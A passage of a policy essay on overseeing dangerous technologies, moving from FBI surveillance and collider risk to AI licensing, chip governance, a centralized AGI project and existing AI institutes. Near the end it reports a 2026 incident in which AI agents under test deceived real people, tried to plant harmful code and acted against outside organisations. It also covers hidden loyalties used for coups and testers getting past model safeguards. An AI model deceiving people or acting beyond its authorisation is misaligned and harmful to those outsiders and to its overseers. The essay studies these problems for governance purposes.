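In April 2022 the court issued an opinion, which the government published with deletions a year later, describing more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, mostly from 2020 and early 2021. FBI staff had looked up 133 people arrested around the time of the 2020 racial justice protests. One analyst had searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, though the Justice Department thought only eight of the search terms were connected enough to foreign influence to justify a search.

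The checks found the violations, which the people affected could not have found themselves. But the court had already ruled in 2018 that the FBI's search rules were inadequate, and it kept approving the programme. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* observes that information, debate and consequences can each occur without the others. Here the court had plenty of information but was slow to impose consequences.

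A change to the FBI's software seems to have reduced its searches for Americans in Section 702 material more than years of criticism did. Until 2021, searches of the bureau's databases included that material unless staff opted out. The FBI then made staff opt in, and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. According to government figures, its searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to 119,000 in 2022, 57,000 in 2023 and 5,500 in 2024. A single investigation of foreign hackers accounted for more than half of the 2021 searches, so the reforms explain only part of the drop in 2022.

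In April 2024 Congress wrote some of these changes into law. The FBI now needs approval from a supervisor or lawyer to search for an American, and may not search only for evidence of an ordinary crime, with a few exceptions. The Justice Department must audit every such search. A proposal to require a warrant failed in the House in a 212–212 tie. In October 2025 the department's inspector general reported that widespread improper searching had stopped, but described a filtering tool that had let staff look through Americans' messages without recording a search.

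This kind of supervision depends on what the agency logs. It works fairly well for a laboratory's access records but would do little to reveal an illegal project that staff never logged.

### Agencies that judge their own experiments

A special court at least oversees government surveillance. But a US agency that wants to run a dangerous experiment mostly decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, the law professor Eric Johnson argues in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*.

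His main example is a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which belongs to the Department of Energy. Before it opened in 2000, some people worried that it might create "strange matter" that would slowly convert the whole Earth into more of it. The laboratory asked physicists to assess the danger. In one of their models, the chance of creating a dangerous particle was no more than 1 in 10,000, which they described as a comfortable margin of error.

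Johnson contrasts this with how agencies treat private companies. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often step in when a product has a one in a million chance of killing one person. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. The physicists' figure was an upper limit on the risk, which may well have been zero. Still, the physicists withdrew the reassuring description after the physicist Adrian Kent criticised it, and said they weren't trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

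Another team made a plainer mistake. It put the risk of the collider destroying the Earth at no more than 1 in 500 million per year, and concluded that the collider was safe to run for 500 million years. If the risk were that high, the chance of destroying the Earth within that time would be 63 per cent. The judge Richard Posner noted that the physicists on Brookhaven's panel either planned to take part in the experiments or wanted the results for their own work.

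No regulator could overrule them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has almost no authority over the Department of Energy's research, and proposals in the 1990s to give it more came to nothing. Courts offer little help either:

- The federal government is immune from lawsuits unless it has agreed to them.
- The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people challenge agencies, but its drafters had rules and licences in mind, and judges can easily find reasons not to apply it to experiments.
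- The Federal Tort Claims Act of the same year allows only compensation after an injury. It also protects decisions that involve policy judgement, and in 1987 a court held that these included safety decisions in atmospheric bomb tests.

People sued to stop the collider and the launch of Cassini, a spacecraft that carried plutonium. None of the cases led to a serious examination of the risk.

In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) argues that courts should hear cases about such risks. Generalist judges know less physics than the laboratory's experts, but they don't need the experiment to go ahead, and they often have to decide which expert to believe. Johnson warns that a laboratory can protect an experiment from challenge by how it frames the question. For instance, asking whether known physics predicts a disaster invites a more comforting answer than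 asking how often physicists make mistakes.

The collider is a dramatic example, but pathogen research is probably a more useful one. Judges who took every imaginable disaster seriously would stop a lot of harmless science, but there is some evidence that courts can handle cases about pathogens. Boston University built a laboratory for the most dangerous pathogens with federal money, and local residents challenged the state's environmental review. In 2007 the highest court in Massachusetts agreed that the review had failed to consider either a less crowded site or the release of a contagious germ. New studies followed, and the laboratory waited about ten years for clearance to do its most dangerous work. This delay may have been excessive, but the judges did not need expertise in virology to see that the review had left out the worst case.

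### Who can dismiss the watchers

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments. They included the inspector general of the Department of Energy, whose office had exposed the broken camera and ignored alarms at Y-12. The law required Trump to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, but he gave neither. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

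In June 2025 Trump also dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member and former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a cause. A few weeks earlier he had ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within eighteen months.

A president who dismisses a regulator gains control over the agency, but voters can at least hold that against him. Dismissing an inspector general does a different kind of damage, because it removes someone who might have told voters about problems they would blame on him.

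Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the dispute led to a Supreme Court ruling on whether Congress can protect such officials. Since 1935, the precedent *Humphrey's Executor* had allowed Congress to bar presidents from dismissing commissioners without a reason such as neglect of duty. The court overruled it by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) describes the ruling as a major expansion of presidential control.

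The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that this power includes making binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies. The court ruled only on the FTC, but similar protections at dozens of other commissions now look precarious. The nuclear commission writes binding rules and enforces them, so a president can probably dismiss its members at will. The court protected the governors of the Federal Reserve in a separate ruling the same day because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new protection agency would lack.

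Even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophes has a reason to support the majority's view. Tabarrok and Caplan fear an agency that can search laboratories and forbid research, and whose leaders nobody can remove. The opposite danger is a president who wants reactors or weapons quickly and dismisses anyone who objects. Limits on dismissal guard against the second danger and make the first only slightly worse, because the president can still dismiss an official for misconduct and Congress can remove one by impeachment.

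The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. Suppose each of a commission's five members independently has a 16 per cent chance of misjudging a project, as in the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse. If approval takes four votes instead of three, the chance of approving a harmful project falls from about 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent, while the chance of rejecting a good one rises from 3 to 18 per cent. For experiments on pandemic viruses, blocking more harmful projects may be worth losing some good ones. The rule should apply only to approvals, because a commission that needs four votes to close a leaking laboratory may act too late. These figures also assume that members judge independently, so they don't hold if members expect to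 lose their jobs for voting no.

### Dividing the agency's work

**Separating promotion from policing** is meant to stop officials from going easy on a technology because they also want it to succeed. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had both policed offshore drilling and collected billions of dollars from it. A separate Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement now polices the drilling. Separation duplicates some staff, and the regulator may know less about the industry.

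Separating the regulation of a technology from its promotion is worthwhile but doesn't end regulatory capture. Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote aviation in 1996. The agency still let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Separation also offers less protection against political pressure if one president can dismiss the heads of both bodies.

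**Splitting custody** addresses theft and misuse by preventing anyone from using the dangerous thing alone. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, does this with the master key that lets computers check that an address is genuine. At each of its two secure sites, seven volunteers from around the world hold the means of reaching the key, and at least three must take part before anyone can use it.

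If each volunteer had a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that three or more of the seven were corrupt would be about 1 in 29,000, assuming they don't recruit one another. If each had a 10 per cent chance of being unable to attend, too few would turn up about once in 5,700 attempts. The arrangement is therefore safer and more dependable than giving the key to one person.

Splitting control works best for codes and for weapons with locks. A virus can't be usefully divided, but two organisations can each hold one of the two keys needed to open its freezer. The main drawback is delay, which matters little for ICANN's key-signing ceremonies because they are scheduled months ahead, but matters a great deal when doctors need an antidote the same night.

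### Getting information out

**An outside accident investigator** would address the problem of agencies investigating themselves, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when sheep died downwind of its bomb tests. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but doesn't regulate airlines. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because it might need to blame the department's aviation regulator. The board can only make recommendations, so it has little power to abuse.

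This design seems to have the best balance of benefits and drawbacks, but it needs accidents to investigate. The board learns from more than a thousand aircraft accidents a year, most of them small. An investigator for dangerous laboratories would have to study near misses, which staff can hide. Aviation partly solves this problem with confidential reports of mistakes, which NASA has collected from pilots since 1976. Pilots can usually avoid a penalty by reporting an unintentional violation within ten days, though this lets some careless people escape punishment. A secret agency would also have to share its secrets with the investigators, adding a few more people who could leak them.

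**Protected whistleblowers** can give some of the warnings that secrecy would otherwise prevent. Under a 1998 law, staff of US intelligence agencies can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has fourteen days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. The agency has to spend time on some mistaken or malicious complaints, and each complaint lets more people learn a secret.

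This channel is weak because the complaint passes through people the president can dismiss. In 2019 the inspector general judged a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. Trump dismissed the inspector general the next year. Staff elsewhere in the government who suffer retaliation can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the Supreme Court has let Trump remove a member of that board too (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A better system would also let staff complain directly to the legislature, and would include the random investigations that Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend to hide who complained.

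**Legislative staff with security clearances** give an oversight body the expertise and time its members lack. Between 2009 and 2012, staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee went through more than six million pages of CIA records on the interrogation of terrorism suspects. They concluded that the CIA had misled the White House and Congress about how brutal the methods were and how well they worked.

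The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of CIA detention and interrogation cost about $40 million, mostly because the CIA insisted that the committee's staff work in a building it controlled and paid contractors to screen the documents. CIA employees also searched the committee's computers there, and the agency's director apologised in 2014. Staff who oversee a secret agency should therefore have their own secure rooms and machines. But expertise doesn't make overseers want to restrain an agency. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had staff with security clearances and still mostly wanted more reactors and bombs.

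### Making powers expire

An **expiry date** addresses emergency powers that outlast the emergency and oversight bodies that stop paying attention. The agency's supporters have to win a vote every few years to renew its powers, which gives legislators who want changes something to bargain with. The 2024 reforms to Section 702 passed because the law was about to expire, and Congress renewed it for only two years. An expiry date can also end a power completely. The part of the Patriot Act that the government had used to collect Americans' phone records lapsed in March 2020, and Congress did not renew it.

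Putting an expiry date in a law can end useful protection as easily as intrusive powers. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security inspected chemical plants whose stocks terrorists might steal or blow up, about 3,200 of them by 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme that July, but one senator, Rand Paul, objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the law expired a few days later. Inspectors lost the power to enforce the security rules, and plants could no longer check new workers against the government's terrorist watch list. Two years later Congress had still not revived the programme.

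Expiry dates suit some powers much better than others. If a power to search people's messages lapses by accident, people regain some privacy, and the agency can ask the legislature to restore the power. If the power to inspect a plant full of chlorine lapses, the hazard remains but the agency can no longer inspect it. A legislature could let surveillance powers expire unless it votes to renew them, and keep inspection powers in force unless it votes to end them.

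## AI: proposals for a central body and the record of existing ones

Anyone designing an agency for AI has little direct experience to draw on. The oldest government bodies that test advanced AI date from November 2023, and most of them can only advise. Under proposals that go much further, an agency might license AI companies, inspect them under a treaty as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites, or build the most advanced systems itself, with everyone else barred from doing so. Several supporters of these ideas have also written about what could go wrong.

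### Licences for the most capable models

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an influential early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. It covers "frontier" models, highly capable general-purpose systems that might be able to do severe harm, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Dangerous abilities can appear in such a model unexpectedly, its developer can't reliably stop users from misusing it, and copies can spread quickly.

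A supervisory authority could publish safety standards, demand information and fine companies that broke the rules. But fines come only after a violation, so Anderljung and colleagues also considered requiring a licence before a company releases a frontier model, and perhaps before it develops one. A development licence would address risks that arise before release, when somebody could steal the model and the company's own staff may already be using it. The United States already regulates some other hazards at the development stage. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and laboratories must register before they handle the most dangerous pathogens.

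The proposal was cautious. Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing was justified only for the most dangerous work, and that it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They also listed ways in which it could backfire:

- Corrupt or authoritarian governments, or narrow political interests, could abuse the power to decide who develops AI.
- The regulator would depend on the companies for expertise, so its rules might favour them.
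- Licences could concentrate power in the few companies that held them.
- The cost of complying could slow research, including research on making AI safer.
- Companies might move to countries with laxer rules.

Several people who wrote the paper worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which the rules would have covered. This shows that much of the expertise was in the industry, but it doesn't show that they were serving their employers. The paper suggested making officials wait before taking industry jobs, rotating staff and consulting outside experts to keep companies from capturing the regulator. It offered less against abuse by governments, leaving others to work out where the regulator should sit, which checks it should face and how little power it could manage with.

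### Inspectors who count chips

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI. The IAEA's inspectors can count plutonium, but a trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. The closest equivalent to plutonium is the specialised chips that developers use to train models.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms. A large training run takes thousands of chips, in a building that uses a great deal of electricity. Governments can measure computing power and physically keep chips from a buyer. A handful of companies also dominate several steps of chip production. An international registry could therefore record who owns the chips, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of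 uranium.

Finding the chips doesn't reveal what they are computing. Inspectors may discover from dust samples that a uranium plant has made material for bombs, but forbidden computations leave no such trace at a data centre. Engineers might build controls into the chips, so that they work only with a valid licence or can't join a very large cluster. Such chips might take several years to develop and deploy, and the controls would not cover the chips that companies already have.

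Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several dangers. A regulator that sees what computers are doing may learn private or commercial secrets, which a hacker could then steal. Letting officials switch chips off remotely would create a single point of failure, because an intruder might gain the same ability. Governments could also use control over chips to suppress dissent, and powerful companies could try to use the controls against competitors.

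They therefore propose five guardrails. Regulators should leave ordinary computers and small-scale AI alone, use methods that protect privacy, and reserve these controls for risks that justify action in advance. They should also regularly review which chips they control and give affected people procedural protection. The first guardrail does the most to limit abuse. In 2024, a cloud customer would have had to spend at least $100 million to reach the amount of computing covered by one American rule, so the rule did not affect ordinary users.

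But a narrow rule misses some dangerous systems. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a hundredth as much computing power as the largest general models of its time. A specialised model that helped to design pathogens might need equally little. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so an inspectorate would have to keep lowering its threshold and watch many more people to keep controlling the same abilities. The 1946 plan for uranium similarly depended on a scarcity that did not last.

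National rules can disappear quickly too. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### A single government project

The most far-reaching proposal would give one project sole authority to build the most advanced systems. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first. Such a project would give the government custody of the technology.

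Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should do this, but asks how to make it less dangerous. Her main safeguards deal with who can stop the work:

- Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people.
- Before each new stage, the developers would have to present evidence that continuing was safe. A board of technical experts would vote, and would need a supermajority to let them proceed.
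- Congress would make the board's decisions binding, but limit them to technical safety. The board would not decide how to use AI against rivals.
- Auditors would check the safety work, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
- A body independent of the developers would track foreign progress, because developers could exaggerate it to justify going faster.

A government project has one real advantage over competing companies. If a company pauses, a less careful competitor may overtake it, whereas a national monopoly can set one limit for everyone in the country. Foreign rivals could still overtake the monopoly. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the project to develop ways of verifying an international agreement to stop, and to be ready to abandon the race.

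Her board is much stronger than most oversight bodies in nuclear history. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, one of her models, can enter American weapons plants and require the Department of Energy to reply to its recommendations, but the department may reject them. The difficulty is protecting her board's members from the president who wants the project to succeed. Since the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026, a president can probably dismiss members of her other model, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, at will.

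Finding members would also be hard. Many people with the right knowledge might already be working for the project, and prominent AI experts do not necessarily know much about the technology's dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the government to prepare for an attempt by insiders to seize power, and says it might have to shut the systems down or send in the military. That plan could work against a group of engineers, but it would do little if the people in command of the military were part of the plot. Her paper doesn't cover the broader danger of concentrated power, though she says it deserves serious attention.

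### The case against one project

That danger is the main subject of *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought concludes that nobody should feel confident that centralising would be good, and guesses, very tentatively, that it would probably do more harm than good. Centralising here means leaving only one project to develop the most advanced models, so the objections don't apply to a regulator that licenses several companies.

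A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but regulation could also reduce it somewhat. Competition also leads companies to look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible, and it may lead them to try to make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

Pooling the West's chips could either ease or intensify the race with China. It might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to pause when the work became most dangerous. But China might pool its own chips in response. The American project might also become slow and bureaucratic, and a government that had justified it as a race would find it politically difficult to stop.

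The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project could have the best protection the government can provide and fewer systems to defend. It would also be the most valuable target in the world, and if it employed more people than the separate companies would have, spies might have more ways in.

Forethought's researchers are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No Western competitor would have the knowledge to expose its misconduct. The project would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall behind. It would also work closely with one president, whereas several companies would remain at least partly independent centres of power. A government could promise to share access and respect checks and balances, but it could break those promises later, and the project's power would make the government harder to stop.

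#### How AI could help a small group take over

Coups have always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the country running, and an attempt can collapse if enough of them refuse. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the soldiers' and officials' work.

They describe three main dangers. Leaders could openly build military and government systems that obey them personally. Someone inside a project could give an AI system a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally until it was time to help a particular person. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a coup or to develop weapons and cyberattacks. They recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outside experts test for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to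 powerful systems.

A central agency could help test AI systems for secret loyalties, but if it is also the only developer, its own leaders might have ordered the loyalties it is testing for. The argument is still mostly speculative, because nobody has carried out a coup of this kind and it assumes AI that can replace soldiers and officials on a large scale. Waiting for an example would be unwise, though, because the first successful coup might be permanent.

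### Whether more projects mean more disasters

Readers challenged Forethought's conclusion in the online discussion *Should there be just one western AGI project*. One objected that every additional project is another chance for something to go wrong. If each project independently has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one does is 14 per cent with three projects and 23 per cent with five.

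One of the essay's authors replied that extra projects also add chances of success. If one careful company discovered how to make AI safe, it could share the method or use its own trustworthy AI to detect problems in others. Suppose each of five projects has a 40 per cent chance of finding a solution. The chance that at least one finds it is about 92 per cent, while the chance that all five find it independently is about 1 per cent.

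The author and the critic therefore disagree about whether one success can protect everybody. The author thought it would for some years, but that one failure could ruin everybody once AI was able to design weapons that might end civilisation. The critic doubted that companies would give valuable methods to their competitors. Both positions are reasonable, and the answer may depend on whether defending against misbehaving AI turns out to be harder than attacking.

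The same critic made a similar argument about theft. If a spy has a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a single project, and a 33 per cent chance against each of three, the chance of at least one theft is about 70 per cent. Dividing the work among three projects would keep the overall risk at 50 per cent only if the risk at each fell to about 21 per cent. These numbers are invented. The critic expected that the government could give very strong security to between two and five projects, but probably not to twenty.

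Another commenter thought centralisation would greatly slow progress, and saw this as an advantage because researchers would have more time to make AI safe. The author found that reasonable, but disliked slowing everything down through bureaucracy, which might also make the project worse at safety. Others argued that a project launched under Trump would go to people who did not take the dangers seriously.

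The author later wrote that conversations since the essay had made them more worried about racing. They still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six. This seems a sensible compromise if the government can regulate both, because two developers can check each other and are few enough to guard properly.

### Sharing the project between countries

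A multinational project might prevent one government from controlling the technology alone. Forethought explores this option in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of papers it presents as work in progress. One of them, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English.

*AGI and World Government* examines the possibility that, if AI began to improve itself quickly, the first successful project might become a world government in practice without anyone having planned it. The project's voting rules could then matter as much as a constitution, and Caplan's worry about a tyranny with no countries outside it would apply to whoever controlled the votes.

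In a podcast on the series, Forethought's researchers discuss as a model Intelsat, an international consortium founded in 1964 that ran communications satellites as a commercial service. Members invested money and voted according to their shares, and the United States began with about 61 per cent. This arrangement might attract an American president who would never accept one vote per country. But if one member can outvote all the others, the partners can object to misuse but not prevent it. They would be better protected if risky decisions needed a large majority, or if the most advanced systems could run only with several members' consent.

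### What existing bodies can do

Nobody has built a project of this kind. Existing public bodies have much less power, and three of the four listed below have none over a company that refuses to cooperate.

| Body | Powers over AI companies | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None in law; tests models that companies let it use | Its minister, who answers to Parliament |
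| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None in law; tests models under voluntary agreements | The Secretary of Commerce, whose department Congress oversees |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information, examine models, require changes and have the Commission impose fines | The European Commission, which answers to the European Parliament and EU courts |
| US Super Intelligence Force | None of its own; coordinates other agencies and recommends action | The President and his chief of staff |

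The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's technology ministry and tests models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. Its testers have found ways round the safeguards of every system they examined, but in December 2025 they reported that this was becoming harder. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Telling companies about the weaknesses it finds is probably AISI's main benefit so far, though AISI can't show how much of the improvement it caused. Because the companies can withdraw their cooperation, AISI has a reason to avoid offending them.

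The US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. That September, OpenAI said that CAISI's testers had found a way for an attacker to take control of ChatGPT Agent, and that the company had fixed the fault within one business day. But when it renamed the institute, the department also gave it the job of defending American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, so CAISI has a mild form of the dual mandate.

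The EU AI Office comes closest to a protection agency. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Through the Office, the Commission can examine a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are too new for their record to show much.

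The AI Office does not issue licences, so companies can release models without its approval. It has no authority over AI built solely for defence or national security, so it could not inspect a European government's secret weapons project. The Office also promotes European AI research and business, which gives it a dual mandate at a time when European politicians are eager to catch up with American and Chinese companies.

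The Office is more accountable than the other three bodies because judges can cancel or change its fines. This mainly protects companies from overly strict enforcement. Citizens who think the Office has been too lenient find it much harder to bring a case to court, and have to hope that journalists or the European Parliament will take an interest.

#### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and benefits and recommend the federal government's role in overseeing it, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America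 dominates in AI*. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027.

The force will also review how agencies learn about AI-related hacks and other failures. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) says that the force will recommend better ways to respond, including under existing powers. The review could be useful because officials can't investigate failures that nobody reports. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) adds that the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

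Trump told the force both to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans' interests. Clayton argues that leading itself makes the country safer, because being second would increase the risks from adversaries. He may be right about some of those risks. But Atomic Energy Commission officials also had sincere reasons for wanting more bombs and reactors, and those reasons still made them worse at judging safety.

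The force answers to the President and his chief of staff, who want the United States to win. Congress did not create it, so no law sets its duties or protects its members. This matters little for now, because the force has no stockpile and can't close a laboratory. It would matter much more if a later order let the same four officials decide who may train advanced AI.

Companies largely regulate themselves in the meantime. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports that technology executives signed a voluntary commitment at the White House shortly before Trump announced the task force, and that he called it "morally binding". A company that broke the commitment might be embarrassed, but it would not have to explain itself to anyone with the power to punish it.

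### The British tests of July 2026

The clearest evidence so far that an AI oversight body can create danger comes from AISI. In late July 2026 its staff were comparing two simulated computer networks used to measure how well AI can carry out cyberattacks. They gave a security challenge to AI agents, which are systems that work through many steps without supervision, and ran it 122 times with seven models.

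In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
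| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into publicly used software and deceived real people to win approval. A volunteer who maintained the software rejected the code. Agents also tried to persuade other people to run harmful programs. One agent left material online that later agents found and used, so the ten runs were not independent failures. Most of the activity came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The rate of 9 in 43 for Mythos 5 is a poor estimate of how often it would behave this way elsewhere.

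AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The investigators found no lasting harm to anyone outside, but wrote that in several cases it was narrowly avoided, and by alert people rather than a technical barrier.

The agents had not broken out of their test environment. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, in order to measure the most that the models could do. Members of the public don't get the models in that form. The report also identifies several mistakes:

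- Some instructions contained errors that made the challenge look impossible by the intended route. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.
- Nobody had specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the open internet. AISI had thought this unnecessary for models that had received safety training.
- No monitoring system was watching the agents as they worked. The alarm came from the institute's general security.
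- AISI had accepted the risks of internet access with earlier models, and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

Shepparton News reports that OpenAI gave a slightly different account of its own model, saying that both of the agent's actions used the internet in ways the instructions did forbid. It is also unclear when the agents understood that they were affecting real people, or whether they thought it was all part of the exercise.

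### Risk from testing, or a danger found early

The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* focused more on the general problem that AI agents' capabilities are growing faster than the systems meant to supervise them. Both descriptions are fair, because AISI exposed outsiders to the models' behaviour but did not create it.

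The behaviour also occurred outside government testing. Earlier in July, OpenAI's own agents had breached Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. On the day AISI published its findings, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester had found similar incidents. Without AISI, someone else would probably have discovered the problem, perhaps later and in a more capable model.

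AISI could have avoided exposing outsiders to this risk, though. It already used finer controls on internet access in its other tests, and it is now adding them to these ones, along with live monitoring. A more restricted test might have been a little less realistic, but it could have blocked the agents' messages from reaching anyone and still shown that the agents were willing to deceive people.

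AISI's staff made a mistake similar to the one in the Dugway case, where laboratories took fewer precautions with anthrax because they believed that someone had already killed it. The staff trusted the developers' safety training, although their job was to suspect that it might fail. Critics predict this kind of complacency, and here it occurred inside the oversight body.

AISI handled the aftermath far better than the Atomic Energy Commission handled its fallout. It disclosed the incident a week after discovering it, admitted its own errors and contacted the people affected. It also said it would work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, on an independent review. That would be worthwhile because AISI was reporting on its own conduct. But METR can't impose consequences, so Parliament or the minister would have to follow up on the review.

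An agency's legal powers are also a poor guide to the danger it can cause. AISI can't order a company to do anything, but while it tests a model with the filters off, it is operating the dangerous technology itself and, in that narrow sense, has temporary custody of it. If twenty countries set up institutes with the same access, there would be twenty places where a test could go wrong. They could lower the risk by sharing results and running the most dangerous tests at only two or three well-protected sites, which would still let one team check another.

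### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Most Americans polled have supported approving AI systems before their release. Anderljung and colleagues cite a poll from January 2022 in which 52 per cent supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. A different survey in April 2023 found 70 per cent support. ChatGPT was released between the two, but the increase may partly reflect differences in how the question was asked.

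People can support regulation but doubt the regulator. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts. In both groups, most people (62 per cent of the public and 53 per cent of the experts) had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Yet 58 per cent of the public and 56 per cent of the experts worried more that regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far.

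These views are consistent, because someone can want strict rules and still expect the government to write weak ones or enforce them badly. Most people in both groups also doubted that companies would develop AI responsibly, so companies were not an obvious alternative.

Trust in national regulation of AI varies widely between countries and depends partly on who is in power. In a Pew survey of 25 countries published in October 2025, 89 per cent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but only 22 per cent of Greeks did. Among Americans, 44 per cent trusted their country and 47 per cent did not. Republicans, whose party held the presidency, were more trusting than Democrats.

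Surveys like these can't show whether an agency would be competent, since few respondents know how officials test a model. They are better evidence of whether it would survive. An agency that half the country regards as the tool of one party may lose its budget or its powers after the next election, just as Biden's reporting rules were dropped after an election. But very high trust can also make people complacent.
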